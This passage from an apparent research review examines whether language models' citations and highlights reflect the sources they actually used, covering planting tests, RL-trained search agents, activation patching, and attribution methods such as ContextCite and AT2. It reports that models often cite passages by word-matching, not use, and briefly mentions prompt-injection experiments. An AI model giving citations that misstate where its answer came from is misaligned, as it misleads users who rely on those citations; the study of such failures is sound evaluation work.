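The results for random passages fit this explanation. On Natural Questions, the two models cited them at nearly the same rate, 12% for Command R+ and 10.8% for Qwen. Command R+ did much worse only on related passages, which it had already judged relevant. Its choice of citations was also already inconsistent, since in 522 of about 1,430 answers it cited fewer passages than it had just selected for citing. A model like this might start citing another relevant passage after almost any edit, and we can't know how often without a control.

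The two studies also planted different words. Wallat and colleagues copied the words Command R+ had marked with a citation, often a name such as "Carl Weathers". Khan and Bhuyan used the four longest words, which may not include the name that answers the question. The models differed in size, training and prompt, and neither study varied these factors one at a time.

For 37% of the questions in Khan and Bhuyan's Natural Questions data, all five passages came from the same document, so an uncited passage could be a close neighbour of the cited one and fairly reasonable to cite. This is unlikely to have raised Qwen's figure much, because the figure is about the same on HAGRID, where the five passages never all come from one document.

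### Search agents rewarded for correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan tested whether a model that learns to find better answers also learns to cite better. They used three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

For *Search-R1* (2025), the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct, such as by exactly matching a reference answer. An agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage would still get the full score. Khan and Bhuyan describe the second agent, ReSearch, the same way.

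The third agent, from *R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), had a broader reward. The agent had to copy out relevant text from its search results before answering. Another model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then answered the question from that text, and the agent scored higher if this second answer was also right. This rewards the agent for finding useful evidence, but it doesn't check whether the agent's own answer depended on it.

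Khan and Bhuyan turned off searching and gave all four models the same passages. The table shows how often each model cited a related passage because of the planted words, in percent:

| Dataset | Original Qwen | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

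None of the agents showed a statistically significant improvement on any dataset. The only significant difference was that R-Search, the one agent whose training rewarded good evidence, did 3.0 points worse than the original model on RAGTruth. It also did slightly worse on the other three datasets, but the pattern weakened when the researchers scored the answers differently or planted words in random passages. Even so, R-Search showed no sign of citing more faithfully.

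The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points. On Natural Questions, an improvement of that size would have halved the rate, so the study could have missed a smaller but worthwhile one. For Search-R1, the 95% confidence interval on that dataset runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse. On RAGTruth, a 7-point improvement was impossible because the original rate was only 2.9%. The data rule out a large improvement on some of the datasets, which is a weaker result than Khan and Bhuyan's conclusion that training a model to answer correctly teaches it nothing about honest citing.

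The format was also unfamiliar to the agents, which had learned to search repeatedly but here had to answer at once from passages they had not chosen. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, possibly because it would normally have searched again. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that agents might cite differently when they can search. Their study also had no model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so they cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

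The researchers suggest adding the planting test to the reward and penalising an agent whenever its citation follows the planted words. This would take little extra work, since it needs no human or model judge. But they always planted the words at the end of a passage, so an agent could learn just to ignore stray fragments there. Varying the position would help, though the reward would still not measure whether the agent had used the passage it cited.

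### Swapping activations between two runs

Planting tests show what a model cites but not how it chooses. Van Dort and Heuss used activation patching to look for the choice inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Activations are the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. Activation patching copies some of them from one run over the corresponding numbers in a second run and measures how the second run's output changes.

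In one run, the model read "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In the other, it read a sentence of similar form and length that was irrelevant to the question. Both runs asked for the capital of Uganda and started the answer with "The capital of Uganda is". After naming the city, the model could either open a square bracket to begin a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers subtracted the model's raw score for the full stop from its score for the bracket. They then calculated how much of the difference between the two runs a patch accounted for:

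share restored = (patched run − irrelevant run) / (relevant run − irrelevant run)

Suppose the bracket leads by 4 with the relevant document and trails by 2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one set of activations from the relevant run into the irrelevant run gives the bracket a lead of 1, the share restored is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.5.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying activations from the relevant run into the irrelevant one shows what is enough to restore a behaviour, while copying in the opposite direction shows what the behaviour needs. If a citation requires two signals, restoring one does nothing, but breaking either one stops the citation. If either signal is enough, restoring one brings the citation back, but breaking one has no effect because the other still produces it. The second case is like the lease with two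 equivalent sentences, except that the redundancy is inside the model.

van Dort and Heuss found a pattern closer to the first case. Disrupting any of many components strongly reduced the tendency to cite, while restoring one component rarely brought it back. They trace the decision through three stages:

- **Early layers:** A component in the first layer enriches the model's representation of "Uganda" in the document. The model then passes this information on to the word "Uganda" in the question.
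- **Middle layers:** Between layers 10 and 20, many components each contribute a little. Disrupting a single attention head, a component that moves information between words, removed more than 60% of the preference for citing. Restoring a single component typically recovered only 10% to 30%.
- **Late layers:** Other components raise the score of the opening bracket relative to the full stop.

Swapping the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question is identical in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss interpret these activations as a flag that the subject of the question also appears in the document, which would mean that the model cites largely because the names match.

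The model's representation of the answer word, "Kampala", was not one of the main drivers of the citation. The researchers had expected it to play a central part if the citation depended on the model having used the document to answer. They suggest that a separate process, running alongside the one that produces the answer, may determine whether the model cites.

The paper is not entirely consistent on this point. It also reports that the earlier signals come together at the answer word, and that a correct answer there is necessary for a citation but not sufficient. Some effect at that position is inevitable, because the model predicts the bracket or full stop from it. The decision may mostly be made before the answer word and only passed on to it.

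Further experiments show that the decision to cite can change while the answer stays the same. When van Dort and Heuss multiplied the outputs of components that favoured citing by 1.2, more than 90% of missing citations appeared and answer accuracy barely changed. Multiplying the outputs of components that citing depended on by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations and slightly reduced accuracy.

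### How far the name-matching result goes

The patching in the internal study covered only one model, which had 8 billion parameters and was released in 2024. It used only examples that shared a single sentence template and in which the model clearly preferred to cite in one run and not in the other. There was also only one document, so the study tested whether the model would cite, not which passage it would choose.

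van Dort and Heuss did try the same components on 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, which require information from several documents. Multiplying their outputs by 1.2 raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. The strict format hid some near misses, but the components evidently do not go far towards explaining how the model chooses among documents.

The comparison between the two runs is also confounded, because the documents differ in two ways. The relevant one contains both the name in the question and the answer, while the irrelevant one contains neither. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. When the model reaches "Uganda" at the end of the relevant sentence, it has already read "Kampala is the capital of". Patching shows that the activations at "Uganda" matter but not what they encode, and they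 could carry the fact itself as well as a sign that the names match.

Testing the model with a document such as "Kenya is a neighbour of Uganda" could distinguish between the two explanations. If the model answered "Kampala" and cited that document, name matching alone would be enough to produce a citation, but if it answered without citing it, the model would have to be checking for something more specific. Without that test, name matching is a plausible but unproven explanation for Llama's citations in this setting, and it fits the planting results.

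### Whether the answer came from memory

A citation that moves to a plot summary because of four copied words is unreliable evidence of where the answer came from. But the move doesn't show that the model answered from memory. Qwen may have taken the answer from the passage about Ledger, which says he played the Joker, and then chosen a citation by comparing wording. The planted words would have changed the citation in that case too.

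The citation in the second run may be faithful. Khan and Bhuyan concede that the copied words are in the planted passage, and that the model might just be obeying the instruction to answer from the passages. Their example makes this quite plausible, because the plot summary mentions the Joker and now ends with "Heath Ledger plays the". The Nixon passage is a much clearer case. The planted words could also have influenced the second answer, even though the model gave the same answer without them. The two equivalent sentences in the lease showed that an unchanged answer does not rule out influence. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the insertion does not change how the model reaches its answer, an assumption they did not verify.

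The follow-up gives some reason to doubt that memory was the usual source. If Command R+ had drawn on memory for the statement that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed, it should have been able to produce that statement whichever passage it was given. But the model repeated its original statement much less often when given only the planted passage than when given the passages it had originally cited. Either the answers often depended on those passages, or the model did not answer from memory when it was given nothing relevant.

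Deswal (2026), in *EviScope*, tested how three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash, responded to 40 questions after the supporting passage was removed. With a simple prompt that let them decline, all three declined every question. When the prompt made the models classify the evidence first, Qwen correctly declined only 8 of the 40. In most of the other cases, it reported a nonexistent conflict between sources rather than answering from memory.

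These results show that the passages determined whether the models answered, but the content of the answers could still have come from training. One of Deswal's questions is about the year of the Sichuan earthquake. A model might classify a passage about the earthquake as relevant, treat that as permission to answer, and then produce "2008" from training. Removing the passage would stop the answer whether the year came from the passage or from training.

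A low support score also doesn't show where a model's claim came from. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored only 0.417 on "citation faithfulness" in a test on scientific questions, and concludes that the model relied mostly on its training. But the score only measures whether the cited passages support the model's claims.

Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how Llama produced its answers, so they cannot say how much that process overlaps with citing. Inspecting the model's internals could help, since *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) found that models use different mechanisms to answer from a document and to answer from memory. The next step is to identify which mechanism produced each answer, then check whether the model cites only when it used the document.

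The tenant could also learn more without looking inside the model by combining the planting test with an edit to the facts. The tenant could change the notice period in sentence three from 24 to 31 hours and see whether the answer changes. The tenant could then copy a few words of the new answer to the end of the sentence about pets and see whether the highlight moves there.

| Answer changes to 31 hours | Highlight moves to the pets sentence | Most likely explanation |
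|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model read sentence three and highlighted it |
| Yes | Yes | The model read sentence three but chose its highlight by matching words |
| No | No | The model answered from memory and highlighted the sentence on the same topic |
| No | Yes | The model answered from memory and chose its highlight by matching words |

The planting studies measured only whether the citation moved, so their figures of 57% and 14% may include many answers that the model took from a document. The tests in which the citation stayed put may also include answers from memory, because four stray words would not change the citation if the model answered from memory and then searched carefully for the best supporting passage.

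## Highlights computed from attention and from repeated deletion

A few copied words can lead a model to cite the wrong passage, so it may be safer not to let the model choose its own highlight. Context attribution instead calculates which sentences influenced the answer, without asking the model. Repeatedly deleting sentences measures their effect on the answer directly, but it requires running the model many times. Attention weights, which the model produces as it writes, take almost no extra computation to obtain, but they do not necessarily show what influenced the answer.

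### What an attention weight measures

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text in layers, and each layer contains several attention heads. Before the model writes a token, each head gives every earlier token a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The head multiplies the information stored at each token by that token's weight and passes on the sum. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it computes 1,024 sets of weights for every token it writes. The simplest attention highlight averages these sets and marks the sentences whose tokens have the highest total weight.

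A large attention weight need not mean a large effect, because the effect also depends on the information at that token. Suppose one head gives a full stop in the lease a weight of 0.7 and the number "31" a weight of 0.2. With a weight of 1, the full stop would raise the score of the answer "31 hours" by 0.1 and the number would raise it by 5. At their actual weights, they raise it by 0.07 and 1.0, so the number contributes about 14 times as much with less than a third of the weight. Later layers can also cancel what a head adds. Partway through the network, a word's position also holds information from earlier words, so a head that attends to "notice" may be picking up the number before it.

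Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) also point out in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that if a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its heads probably attend to text relevant to both words, although the model will write only one.

The best-known evidence against using attention as an explanation comes from Jain and Wallace (2019). *Attention is not Explanation* found that attention weights agreed poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and that the weights could often be changed without changing the output much. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that finding other weights that give the same output does not make the original weights a false explanation, because a decision can have more than one valid explanation. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each input, without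 showing that a trained model would ever produce such weights. Both papers studied small networks that predate today's language models. For current models, a more useful question is whether the weights predict how the output changes when somebody deletes the text.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, set out to predict the effect of any deletion from a small number of trials. Their method has five steps:

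1. A program splits the document into sentences and takes one statement from the model's answer.
2. It deletes a random set of sentences, giving each sentence a 50% chance of removal.
3. The model reads what is left, with the question and the part of the answer that came before the statement. It does not write a new answer, but computes the probability of the original statement.
4. The program repeats the deletion, usually at least 32 times, and converts each probability to log-odds.
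5. It fits a formula that predicts the log-odds from the sentences present:

predicted log-odds = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v is 1 for a sentence that is present and 0 for one that is missing, and d is the number of sentences. The weights w are the highlight scores. The program fits them with LASSO, which penalises large weights and sets most of the small ones to exactly zero. The resulting model is sparse, meaning only a few sentences have a nonzero score.

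Take a lease with three sentences. Sentence A sets the rent, sentence B requires 31 hours' notice before repairs, and sentence C lets either side end the lease with 60 days' notice. There are only eight combinations, so a program can try them all. These results are invented:

| Sentences kept | Log-odds of "31 hours" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7.0 | 0.001 |
| A | −7.0 | 0.001 |
| B | 5.0 | 0.993 |
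| C | −8.0 | 0.0003 |
| A and B | 5.1 | 0.994 |
| A and C | −8.0 | 0.0003 |
| B and C | 4.0 | 0.982 |
| A, B and C | 4.0 | 0.982 |

Each combination appears once, so the weight of a sentence before the penalty is the average log-odds with it minus the average without it. For sentence B, this is 4.525 − (−7.5) = 12.025. The same calculation gives 0.025 for A and −1.025 for C. The penalty setting that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use, 0.01, moves each weight here 0.04 toward zero, stopping at zero. The final scores are 0 for A, 11.985 for B and −0.985 for C, so the program highlights B. C's negative score means that its mention of 60 days makes the model slightly less likely to answer "31 hours".

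For a longer document, a random sample of deletions can be enough, because few sentences usually matter to any one statement. In one of the paper's examples, 32 deletions gave accurate predictions for a text of 98 sentences. The number of deletions needed grows roughly in proportion to k log d, where k is the number of sentences that matter and d is the number of sentences in the document. If k stays the same, going from 100 sentences to 10,000 only doubles the number of deletions needed.

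Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the scores by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the log-probability of the statement fell. They also made new random deletions and tested whether the scores ranked their effects correctly. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat average attention, gradients, text similarity and deleting one sentence at a time. The tests covered news summaries and two kinds of questions about Wikipedia. Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft. A method that works on one model may therefore fail on another.

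Both checks favour ContextCite because they measure how well the scores predict the effects of deletions, which is what the scores are fitted to do. The paper's experiments with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document, are a more independent test because the researchers knew what had caused the response. When an attack succeeded, ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time. These are easy cases, since a successful attack has a very large effect.

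Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and ContextCite gave its highest score to a sentence about a war protester who had set himself on fire, rather than to the planted text. This looked like a mistake, but the model still refused when the researchers removed the planted text. Few people would have guessed that the sentence about the protester was the cause, and a model asked to justify its refusal might well have given a different reason.

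Cohen-Wang and colleagues put the computation needed for repeated deletion at about 32 times that of the original response, although the runs can take place in parallel and the same deletions can be reused for every statement in the answer. *AttnTrace* (2025), which presents a rival method, reports that ContextCite and similar methods often take hundreds of seconds per response.

### Learning which heads to trust

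AT2, short for Attribution with Attention, makes the deletions once, during training, and then uses attention for every new answer. The AT2 study started from the observation that attention heads differ greatly. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini was given a report on an American football match and listed a player's three field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 concentrated on those three numbers in the report, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated text. When attention was averaged over all the heads, a seemingly arbitrary token scored highest.

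AT2 therefore gives each head a coefficient, θ:

score of a sentence = θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + … + θ_H a_H

Here a is the attention that a head gives the sentence, averaged over the tokens of the statement, and H is the total number of heads. Suppose a model had only two heads. The first gives the notice clause 0.6 and the ban on pets 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The ban on pets has the higher simple average, 0.45 to 0.35. But if training sets the coefficients to 5 and 0.2, the notice clause scores higher, 3.02 to 0.66.

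To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and made 32 random deletions in each. The coefficients started out equal, which is the same as average attention. Training then adjusted them until the total score of the remaining text tracked the log-odds of the original statement as closely as possible. This took the equivalent of about 64,000 runs of the model. ContextCite needs at least 32 runs for every answer, so AT2 takes less computation in total after about 2,000 answers.

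On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients, and it performed about as well as ContextCite with many deletions. Scoring a new answer took less than half as long as running the model once. The attention weights evidently contained useful information about the effects of deletion, even in Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. This supports a middle position in the 2019 dispute, since some heads are good evidence of influence and many are not.

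The evidence is mixed on how well the coefficients carry over to new tasks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that AT2 did about as well after training on a general set of instructions as after training on the task itself. *AttnTrace*, however, found AT2 less accurate than its own method at tracing answers to malicious text, and attributes this partly to attention heads that matter for one task but not for another. Both findings could be right because the tasks differ, so a company that wants to use AT2 on leases should test it on leases first.

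### Reading the source from one head

*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* extends this idea by reading the highlight from a single attention head. In extractive question answering, the model copies its answer from the document. To find the heads that do the copying, the researchers built 1,000 examples in which the document contradicts well-known facts. In one, they moved the Space Needle from Seattle to New York, so a model that answers "New York" must have taken the answer from the document. In a second set, they replaced the answer with a dash, so a correct answer must come from the model's memory.

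They then used activation patching, replacing the model's activations with those from an unrelated question and document, to find the circuit, meaning the components without which the answer becomes unlikely. When the answer came from the document, replacing about 10 attention heads cut its average probability below 5%. They had to replace more than 30 heads to get a comparable effect for answers from memory.

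In each model they studied, including Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, at least one of the copying heads concentrated its attention on the answer's location in the document. Their method, AttnAttrib, finds where that head's attention peaks for each token of the answer and highlights the surrounding text. It needs no extra run of the model, because the model already computes the attention weights while answering.

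AttnAttrib's passages matched the reference passages more often than those found by gradients or text similarity, or those the models named when asked. This comparison partly measures plausibility, because the reference for ordinary questions is the passage that should contain the answer. AttnAttrib was also less accurate on questions that require several facts. For Llama-3-8B, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.59 on one-step questions to 0.43 on five-step questions.

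The paper also reports that when the document contained only a dash and the model answered from memory, the same head still attended strongly to the dash. The head shows where the document should give the answer, whether or not the model took it from there, which limits what the highlight can prove. In the usual 24-hour lease, AttnAttrib would probably highlight sentence three even if the model had answered from memory, a mistake that a computed highlight should avoid.

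| Method | Preparation | Extra work per answer | Accuracy against average attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | None | Little or none | |
| ContextCite | None | At least 32 runs | Slightly better on Llama-3-8B, much better on Phi-3-mini |
| AT2 | About 64,000 runs | Less than half a run | Consistently better |
| AttnAttrib | Tracing the circuit on up to 1,000 questions | None | Not among the main comparisons |

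### A test in which the answer reveals the source

Most of these results depend on deletion or on assumptions about which passages should matter. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) built a more direct test in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, accepted by *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026. They first asked each model a question without any document. They then gave it documents that contradicted its answer, so that the new answer would show where it came from.

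One question was where Newport County A.F.C., a Welsh football club, has its headquarters. From memory, the model answered "Newport". The researchers then used four set-ups:

| Set-up | What the model read | Answers that reveal the source |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | The club is based in Ankara | Newport (memory) or Ankara |
| Irrelevant | A wrestling company is based in Santiago | Newport (memory) or Santiago |
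| Double-conflicting | One passage places the club in Ankara, another in Calgary | Ankara or Calgary |
| Mixed | The Santiago passage, then the Ankara passage | Santiago or Ankara |

They compared four ways of scoring each token:

- **Feature ablation** is a deletion method that replaces one token at a time with a meaningless filler.
- **Integrated gradients** moves in small steps from an input made entirely of filler to the real text, and adds up how sensitive the answer is to each token along the way.
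- **Plain attention** reads the weights of one head in the last layer, the one most closely tied to the answer.
- **MechLight**, the researchers' own method, searches every layer for the head that most favours the model's answer over its rival, such as "Ankara" over "Newport", and reads that head's weights.

The five models were GPT2-XL, two Pythia models and two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. All of them are now old. These are the main results for a single conflicting document:

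| Method | Uncertainty about the source removed | Answer-word score |
|---|---|---|
| MechLight | 16.5% | 0.345 |
| Feature ablation | 19.8% | 0.175 |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | 0.310 |
| Plain attention | about 9% | 0.147 |

The middle column measures how well the five highest scores can be used to tell whether the model relied on the document or its memory. A figure of 100% would mean the source could always be identified. The last column shows 1 divided by the rank of the answer word, given as a mean for plain attention and a median for the other methods. A score of 0.333 corresponds roughly to third place.

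MechLight did best overall. Feature ablation was slightly better in this set-up at showing whether the answer came from the document or the model's memory, but its results varied much more between models and datasets. With two conflicting documents, MechLight removed 24.9% of the uncertainty about which one the model had used, compared with 17.9% for feature ablation. Even the best methods in the test therefore left a reader with most of the original uncertainty about where the answer came from.

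Sun and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients and plain attention have no value for showing which source a model used. This is too harsh on integrated gradients, which came second at finding the answer word. The result for plain attention does not apply directly to the average over all heads, because the test used a single head in the last layer. MechLight also uses attention weights, and it does better because it picks a better head.

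MechLight also used information that an ordinary user would lack. To choose a head, it needs both the model's answer and the rival answer, and it looks for a different head depending on which one the model gave. But anyone who knows that "Ankara" comes from the document and "Newport" from the model's memory can identify the source from the answer alone. The test shows that some heads carry the right information, but not that a program could find them when the document and the model's memory agree.

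### Length, position and a misleading deletion score

Every method did worse on longer documents. Two of the datasets have passages of about 40 tokens, and the other two have passages of roughly 600 to 700. On the longer passages of ConflictQA, all four methods often failed to rank the answer word among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

Sun and colleagues examined 50 failures from each dataset. In each failure, the model had copied its answer from the document, but none of the top five tokens was the answer. In the short passages, about a third of these highlights fell on words such as "The" or on punctuation. In ConflictQA, about half fell on names or descriptions near the answer. Highlighting the whole sentence would include the answer in many of these near misses, which is a good reason to compute highlights for sentences rather than words.

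The position of a passage also affected the highlights. When a model read two long passages, feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the second, which is closer to the question, while the two attention methods tended to favour the first. The pattern remained when the researchers swapped the passages. The test cannot show whether this reflects how the models treat position or a flaw in the methods. In the forty-page lease, an attention method might highlight the first notice clause even though the model had used the later one for furnished flats.

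The study also shows that a poor highlight can get a good deletion score. In every reported comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, masking the tokens chosen by plain attention reduced the answer's probability more than masking those chosen by MechLight. Yet plain attention was much worse at showing which source the model had used. For example, deleting the football club's name could make "Ankara" unlikely without showing that the model had read "Ankara" in the document.

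### When the document repeats what the model knows

Sun and colleagues tested only documents that contradict the model's memory, and they call the case where the two agree an open problem. To study this case, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, controlled what the models had learned by training them on a set of cybersecurity documents, and compared the highlight scores before and after. They tested ContextCite and three related methods on Llama 3 8B and two Qwen3 models.

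The training greatly changed the rankings. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the rankings before and after training ranged from 0.36 to 0.43, depending on the method, where 1 means identical rankings. Each question in the researchers' new dataset has six passages, and two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.3. The methods also failed to distinguish passages that repeated something the model had learned in training from passages that contained new information.

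Trinh and colleagues call the scores unfaithful because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score even after the model has learned the same fact. That standard mixes support for the answer with influence on it. If the model no longer needs the passage, a lower score may accurately measure the passage's effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat low scores for facts the model already knows as a consequence of measuring influence, though they admit that users may find these scores confusing.

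The practical criticism is still sound. As with any deletion test, a reader can't tell from a low score alone whether a sentence is irrelevant or is relevant but not needed for the model to reach its answer. Someone using ContextCite to shorten the 24-hour lease might delete sentence three, the only sentence that could confirm the answer.

### Sentences that work together

Separate scores for sentences, like those for words, cannot show how they combine. Suppose one sentence of the lease reads, "The notice period for repairs appears in Schedule 2," and Schedule 2 reads, "31 hours." The model needs both. In another lease, two sentences each state the full rule, and either is enough. The invented log-odds of "31 hours" might be:

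| Sentences kept | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −7 | −7 |
| First only | −7 | 5 |
| Second only | −7 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

A linear fit without a penalty gives every sentence in both leases a score of 6. The scores are identical although the sentences play opposite roles. To separate the two cases, the program has to score the pair as well, by comparing the result for both sentences with the results for each alone and for neither:

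interaction = f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither)

This gives 5 + 7 + 7 − 7 = 12 when the model needs both sentences, and 5 − 5 − 5 − 7 = −12 when either is enough.

The same problem arises with real questions. Llama-3-70B had to name an artist who had worked with the band King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. It answered "Steven Wilson", and ContextCite gave a score of 7.96 to text about the album's release and 5.17 to text listing King Crimson among the artists Wilson had worked with. Both highlights are sensible, but the scores do not show that the question depends on the two facts together.

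The number of pairs and larger groups grows quickly with the length of the document. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by assuming that only a few groups matter. Earlier methods for scoring interactions could handle about 20 parts of an input, and SPEX can handle about 1,000. It reproduced the model's outputs up to 20% more accurately than methods that score each part separately. AT2 does not score interactions, because its formula only adds up the attention to each sentence.

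Sentences also depend on one another for their meaning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If a program deletes the second sentence, "he" refers to John. The deletion changes the meaning of the third sentence, and the second sentence's score will include the effect of that change.

Deletion can also miss a source when one part of an answer depends on an earlier part. If a model writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," ContextCite may find a source for the year but none for the age. The model can work out the age from its own previous sentence, so deleting the document's sentence about the birth has little effect on it. *Tokengeist* (2026) addresses this in long conversations between models and software tools by tracing each step back to the one before it. This recursive version of AT2 scored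 far higher than a single application of AT2 on every model for which the paper gives a detailed comparison.

### What a calculation adds, and who can run it

Computed highlights still have one advantage over a model's own highlights. The program chooses sentences by their estimated effect on the answer, so it can return text that doesn't support the answer. If the model mistakes the 60 days in the lease for the notice period for repairs, ContextCite should highlight the sentence containing that number, while a search for support may find no passage to cite. If ContextCite gives every sentence a low score, the reader at least learns that the answer may not depend on the document.

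A user can also check the calculation by setting aside a few deletions and testing whether the fitted formula predicts their effects, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest. If it does not, the user should distrust the scores for that answer. Checking a highlight that the model writes requires a separate deletion test.

However, most users of commercial chat services cannot run these methods. AT2, AttnAttrib and MechLight require the attention weights. ContextCite does not, but it needs the probability that the model gives to a particular piece of text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) works with models that return only text. To test its highlights, it has the model write a new answer from the altered input and uses an entailment classifier to check whether the original statement still follows from that answer.

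The tenant could make a crude version of ContextCite by hand by pasting 32 random selections of the lease's sentences into new chats and counting how often the model gives the original answer. Suppose half of the selections include sentence three. With the 31-hour lease, the model should answer "31 hours" in all or nearly all of the 16 chats with the sentence and none of the 16 without it. With the 24-hour lease, if the model guesses "24 hours" 80% of the time without the sentence, it would give that answer in about 16 chats with the sentence and 13 without it, and chance could easily produce a difference that small.

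## Using a second model to test what an explanation reveals

Suppose a language model screens job applications and explains that it rejected an applicant for lacking a required certificate. If that was the only reason, the model should accept the same application with the certificate added and still reject it if only the applicant's name changes. Anyone who reads the explanation can make these two predictions and check them. More generally, a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar inputs. Researchers call this property simulatability, and they now usually have a second language model make the predictions.

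### From simulatability to a normalised score

The basic score is the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. Human observers used to make the predictions. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) cites work by Hase and colleagues from the same year, in which scores from trained models correlated moderately to highly with scores from people.

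If the observer has to predict the answer being explained, the explanation can give it away. Hase and colleagues adjusted their score for such leaks. Chen and colleagues (2024) instead asked the observer to predict the model's answer to a different question, a method known as counterfactual simulatability. They measured accuracy only with the explanation, and used a language model to write the follow-up questions. In one example, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the observer must know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention.

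Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, took their follow-up questions from real data and restored the comparison with no explanation. They also divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible, and called the result Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the observers' accuracy was 72.50% without explanations and 82.05% with them. NSG is therefore (0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 / 0.2750, or 34.7%. In 1,000 predictions, the explanations would reduce errors from 275 to about 180. An NSG of 100% would mean the explanations removed every error, and a negative NSG means they made the predictions worse.

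The division makes models easier to compare, but it can make a small improvement look large. An observer whose accuracy rises from 98% to 99% gets the same NSG, 50%, as one whose accuracy rises from 50% to 75%.

### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs

In one task, the first model reads a short patient profile that includes age, type of chest pain, cholesterol and blood pressure. It says whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. The second model, the predictor, sees that profile, the first model's answer and another profile from the same dataset that differs in one or two features. It predicts the first model's answer for the new profile, first without the explanation and then with it.

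Mayne and colleagues took 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets. Six are tables of patients, employees, bank customers and census respondents, which the researchers turned into sentences. The seventh consists of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. The 18 models came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and five other models or members of those families acted as predictors. These are the averages over the five predictors for ten of the models:

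| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
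| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations from all 18 models helped, with NSG ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. In the Qwen 3 family, NSG rose with each increase in model size. However, Gemma 3 4B scored highest overall, and the proprietary models showed no clear trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 33.8%, above the larger Opus, and Gemini 3 Flash scored above Gemini 3 Pro. Very small models evidently explain themselves badly, but beyond a modest size, the results give no reason to expect better explanations from a more capable model.

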